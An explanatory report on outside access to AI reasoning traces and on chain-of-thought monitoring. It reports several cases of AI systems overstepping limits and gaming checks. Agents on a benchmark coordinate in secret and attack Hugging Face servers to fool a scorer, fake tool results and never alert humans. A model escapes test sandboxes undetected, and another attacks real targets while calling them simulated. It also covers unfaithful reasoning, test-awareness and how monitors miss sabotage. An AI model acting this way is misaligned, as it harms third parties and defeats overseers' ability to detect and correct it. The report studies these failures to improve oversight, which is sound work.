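Anthropic argues that copying is a safety risk because a copy can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards against uses such as bioweapons and cyberattacks. If the copier then publishes the copy's parameters, nobody can take them back. According to ASIS International, an April 2026 White House memo by Michael Kratsios also warned that distillation lets foreign actors deliberately strip out security protocols.

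Some evidence supports this. Hartman and colleagues cite studies in which distilled models lost their teachers' safety training, and the self-jailbreaking experiments on models trained further on mathematics or programming suggest the same. A rival that collects only Claude's best code and reasoning would have few examples of Claude refusing anything.

But the rival could add its own safety training, and if it chooses not to, its models will lack safeguards whether or not it copies Claude. Copying adds to the danger only by making those models more capable. Anthropic says the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but doesn't estimate how much. The experiments on rebuilt and elicited traces can't provide an estimate either, because their student models were far too small.

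Google presents the problem mainly as theft of intellectual property. It says distillation doesn't usually put ordinary users at risk and mostly threatens the companies that develop and sell models. Lu and colleagues note that the major providers' terms restrict customers from training competing models on their outputs. If safety were the only concern, a provider could make an exception for a competitor with good safeguards. The commercial motive is enough to explain why companies hide traces. Safety is a useful additional argument for the most capable models, especially in areas like hacking, but it would be more convincing if the companies showed how much ability a copier gains.

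In testimony to the US Senate, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner warned that some measures against distillation could backfire, for instance by making American companies less competitive. Toner (2026) preferred measures that also help against other threats, such as sharing intelligence and monitoring for misuse. She added that companies must not use intellectual property concerns as an excuse to withhold information that could help governments. A company can keep reasoning traces from rivals and still show them to an evaluator who agrees not to pass them on.

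## Outside evaluators who get to read the raw reasoning

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI then let three outsiders read the agents' raw reasoning, which it doesn't show to customers. Two worked for METR, and the third came from Redwood Research on a contract with METR. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

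### What OpenAI handed over

About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 joined the attack.

METR received more than 70,000 of these messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw reasoning. The team had only about 285 transcripts on its first visit, which lasted two days. OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that could easily miss agents that thought about joining and decided not to.

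METR's drafts mentioned the gaps, and OpenAI invited the team back twice. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR then drew 100 messages at random and checked whether the transcripts included the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that they covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check couldn't have exposed anything missing from both, but it was much better evidence than the company's assurance alone.

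The terms favored OpenAI, which set the dates that METR could investigate. The two sides agreed on seven questions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free API credits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. In return, METR could state whether the removals mattered, and it wrote that none did except where noted in the report.

METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI therefore applied its commercial reason for hiding traces even to short excerpts from a model it does not sell.

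### What the reasoning showed about motive

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI initially reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark. Anyone looking only at their actions would probably have thought the same. After reading the agents' reasoning, METR concluded that most were more interested in how the benchmark scored their work than in the solutions.

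Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete as instructed. They soon found another way to produce the correct answers, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. They hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how to fool the scorer. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have just submitted their answers.

METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several reasons.

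| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were mainly motivated by the scorer, and about 30% by solutions or records. METR didn't check these labels in detail and found the two motives hard to separate, so the figures change the emphasis of the first account more than they contradict it. They still matter for prevention, because removing the impossible tasks might have removed the most common motive, while better protection for the answers wouldn't have.

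The reasoning also showed that agents knew the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An agent that had misunderstood its limits might have taken the same actions. Another agent recognized the activity as malicious and stayed out of it, but in a log of actions it would look busy with something else. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human or reporting the activity another way, but none did.

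In about 7% of the transcripts, the record of actions included tool results that the agents had faked, though the cases METR found were small, obvious tests. In one of them, a command returned the wrong word, and the agent remarked in its reasoning that the fake had worked. The reasoning also showed that the agents were trying to deceive the scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that any of them wanted to hide from people.

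The agents showed no sign of trying to fake their reasoning, apparently because they assumed the scorer wouldn't read it. METR suggests they may have learned this in training, since OpenAI tries not to train on reasoning traces, but it isn't sure. If so, that is a reason to keep rewards away from the trace, because METR learned most about the agents' motives from the only part of the record they had no reason to falsify.

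### What stayed out of reach

METR could not run the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR therefore couldn't test the motives the agents stated in their reasoning by putting the same model in the same situation with a solvable task and seeing whether it still joined the attack.

The agreement also excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI has said that its agents were using unsanctioned message boards during training from May and continued to compromise its own infrastructure after 13 July. The investigation covered neither, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also noted its narrow date range.

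The transcripts were also too long for three people to read. Many contained millions of tokens. Two million tokens is about 1.5 million words, which would take about 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. One person working full-time would need about 65 years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length.

METR had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. One agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change and labelled it harmless diagnostics. Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and METR called the analysis "substantially misleading". METR found no case of Sol lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one.

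Readers disagreed about how much the investigation was worth. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued against calling the report independent because OpenAI could redact it and decide whether to invite METR again. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return twice when the first set of data proved inadequate. METR's staff acknowledged that a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. OpenAI wrote in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the assessment had informed its own analysis.

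### Earlier access for METR and Apollo Research

OpenAI had shown METR raw reasoning before, when METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025. METR had access to the model's traces for several weeks before release. OpenAI also answered questions about how it had trained the model, which could help METR judge how far to trust the traces. Some traces contained speculation that GPT-5 was being tested, and even that METR had written the task. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

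Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had its access through something closer to a joint experiment. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to avoid "covert actions", such as withholding information the user should have. The rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

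The traces made that result less reassuring. The models often wrote that they were probably being tested, and Schoen and colleagues found evidence that this belief itself reduced covert behavior, so it may explain some of the improvement. An evaluator who saw only the actions would have had much less reason to doubt the result.

Evaluators may also be unable to interpret reasoning that a company has given them full access to. Some of o3's reasoning, for example, used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "vantage" and "watchers" in ways that don't match ordinary English. In some passages the context suggests that "watchers" means the people supervising the model, but in others the word seems to mean very little. METR had a similar problem in 2026 and put angle brackets around the parts of its paraphrases where it wasn't sure what the agent had meant.

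Preparing transcripts for an outside evaluator can reveal problems before the evaluator reads them. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three cases in which Claude had entered real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company found a set that its search had missed. One of those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

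### How much more a monitor catches with the trace

Researchers can measure how much the reasoning adds to detection by planting or identifying misbehavior in advance, then giving a monitor different parts of the same records. They can't measure this from incidents, because nobody knows how many cases went unnoticed by every reader.

In the March 2025 work that also penalized a model's "bad thoughts", Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-4o to detect two known ways in which a reasoning model was cheating on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught 60% of the cheating when it read only the model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it could also read the reasoning.

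That experiment covered one type of task and cheats that the researchers already knew about. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, published in December 2025, used 13 evaluations in 24 environments. They were of three types:

- The researchers change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to work out whether the change affected the answer.
- The model solves a problem that has only a few possible methods, and the monitor has to identify which one it used.
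- The model produces work that may have a particular property, such as a deliberate flaw, and the monitor has to say whether it does.

OpenAI scored each monitor by multiplying two rates:

score = (share of real cases caught) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

Suppose 100 programs contain a deliberate flaw and 100 don't. A monitor that catches 80 of the flawed programs and clears 90 of the sound ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every program scores zero, because it clears none of the sound ones.

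Monitors that read the reasoning did better than those that saw only the model's actions, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Asking the model follow-up questions and reading its reasoning about them helped further. OpenAI described most of the models it tested as fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. An outside evaluator can't repeat these tests on OpenAI's closed models without OpenAI's permission.

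Access to a model's reasoning doesn't always help a monitor. *CoT Red-Handed* (2025), by Arnav and colleagues, found that a monitor reading the reasoning did better on subtle sabotage than one that saw only actions, but worse on some obvious cases, because the reasoning included plausible excuses. The best method scored the actions and the reasoning separately, then combined the scores. It caught about twice as much subtle sabotage as the action-only monitor. In *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, Brodsky (2026) reports a related warning from newer research that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

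Monitoring only a model's actions also has problems, and they seem to be growing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, told models to try to escape simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can do. The monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, 45% of the escape attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 actually made in the weakest sandbox succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with below 15% for earlier models.

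Those percentages exclude refusals. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The result is still a warning for any company whose monitors can't see the reasoning.

### Summaries remain almost untested

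None of these experiments tested the kind of summary that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic gives its customers. No published study seems to have compared how much misbehavior a monitor catches when it reads a provider's own summaries with how much it catches when it reads the traces from the same runs.

A monitor reading a summary could perform anywhere between the two figures from Baker and colleagues. If the summary keeps a plain statement of a plan to cheat, the monitor might do nearly as well as it would with the trace. But the summary might leave out the plan, as some of the summaries described earlier left out guesses and doubts.

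Sol's misleading write-up for METR is a warning about the same process, since Sol was condensing a long transcript for someone who couldn't read all of it. But Sol was doing a different job from a summarizer for customers, and one example doesn't show how often this happens. Until somebody runs the comparison, a company that relies on summaries to supervise the agents it pays for doesn't know what information it is missing.

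### When the reason isn't in the trace

Access to the raw reasoning doesn't help if the model never wrote down what influenced it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored one answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, it had almost certainly used the hint, so a faithful trace should mention it.

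Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models in environments with a deliberate flaw that let them earn rewards without solving the task. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in most environments they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of their traces.

Traces can still be useful despite these results. A model can follow a simple hint without working anything out, so it has little need to write about it. When METR ran a similar test later in 2025 with hints that were hard to decode, the traces nearly always showed the model decoding them. Korbak and colleagues had already made this distinction when they argued that a model has to write down its reasoning on hard tasks. A break-in that takes days is much more like the hard hints than the simple ones.

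The problem is that models can do more and more without writing anything down. AISI measured this with mathematics problems, rating each by how long it would take a strong competition student. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems rated at about 40 minutes with no written working, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. The range of tasks for which a model must write out its reasoning is clearly shrinking, though planning an attack is not the same as solving a mathematics problem.

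AISI also found that newer models were better than older ones at omitting specified content when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In March 2026, OpenAI had presented models' poor control over their own reasoning as good news for safety. AISI gave no figure for how often models omit content in ordinary use.

By November, OpenAI's own researchers expected models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they improved. Their paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), traces the two abilities to different causes. Models that predict text better can solve more without written reasoning, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what the trace contains.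 The researchers reach their conclusion even though they call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability.

AISI had warned of this in May 2026 in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew on 25 expert interviews. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

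### When the model suspects a test

In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) lists this among several signs that oversight is getting harder. The model may not have been certain each time. But Schoen and colleagues had found that such suspicions can make a model behave better, so good behavior in that test is poor evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

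AISI could count the model's suspicions that it was being tested because they appeared in its reasoning traces. If the figure falls to 20% for the next model, evaluators won't be able to tell from the traces alone whether that model has fewer suspicions or writes fewer of them down.

Models can also suspect they are being tested when the situation is real, as AISI learned from its own accident. In July 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations.

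In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and studied the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

A reader who believed the trace would conclude that the model had made an honest mistake. Its answers to the direct questions suggest it had enough information to avoid that mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, and warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behavior as important evidence even if the model reasoned that nothing was real.

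The same objection applies to METR's findings about motive, since most of them depend on what the agents wrote, but they have some independent support. The agent that coordinated much of the early work on the message board mostly assigned other agents to find ways to make their cheating look legitimate to the scorer. Agents would hardly have put so much effort into this if the scorer had only been an excuse.

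### Who decides on access

In nearly all these cases, the company that built the model decided who could read its reasoning. European and Californian rules have changed this only a little.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring companies to show their models' reasoning. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, including the models' chains of thought where available. Signatories also agree to provide versions with the fewest safeguards. The code makes an exception for models that qualify as similar to one already found safe.

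The code is voluntary, and each company selects its evaluators under criteria it publishes. The access applies to models on the market. OpenAI never sold the research model behind 95% of the Hugging Face agents, so this part of the code would probably not have given METR a right to any of that model's transcripts. The AI Act itself lets the European Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, but it doesn't specifically mention reasoning traces.

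California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use outside evaluators, and state with each new model how much those evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally, which could include an unreleased model. But the law doesn't require a developer to hire an evaluator or show one any reasoning, so a company could comply by stating that no outside evaluator took part.

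METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing the work or at least reviewing it. One LessWrong commenter went further and asked for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, with a law to compel companies to provide it if an incident is severe enough. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) makes a broader legal argument that progress in AI's abilities must not reduce people's ability to scrutinize it.

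Compulsory access would solve the problem that bothered METR's staff, who had to consider whether a critical report would keep them from being invited back. But it wouldn't by itself provide enough people to read the transcripts or a trustworthy AI to help them.

### A few trusted readers or everyone

Panfilov and colleagues propose that providers open the reasoning of their older models to all users. This would reverse the usual arrangement, in which a few people see the newest models' traces under an agreement and everyone else sees summaries or nothing.

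Some records can be shared with only a few readers. The Hugging Face transcripts contained attack methods and stolen credentials, so OpenAI could hardly have published them in full. Evaluators can also see a model before its release, when a bad finding might still change the company's plans. Opening older models wouldn't make sensitive records safe to publish or allow outside review of a new model before its release.

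But a small group can answer only a few questions, and its access depends on the company's goodwill. If anyone could read an older model's traces, researchers could compare them with the provider's summaries and finally measure how much a monitor loses by reading only the summaries. They could also repeat the hint experiments on a model that millions of people had used, instead of relying on small open-weight models or the company's own figures. Researchers the company would never have invited could take part.

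The usual commercial objection is weaker for an older model, because rivals can learn less from its traces once they have models of similar quality. Anthropic also set a precedent when it showed every customer the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The safety objections are stronger. The H-CoT attack worked on o3-mini using imitations of o1's displayed reasoning, so old traces might help someone attack a newer model from the same company. The provider would also have to filter harmful material out of the traces and mark what it removed. A company that expects to publish a model's traces in two years has some reason to make them presentable now, though less than if customers could read them immediately.

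Results from old models may also become outdated quickly, as the jump from six minutes to 40 in AISI's mathematics tests suggests. Public access to older traces would therefore be a poor substitute for letting evaluators read the newest traces, but it would be easy to add. Anthropic could begin with Claude Opus 4.1, which it has already retired.
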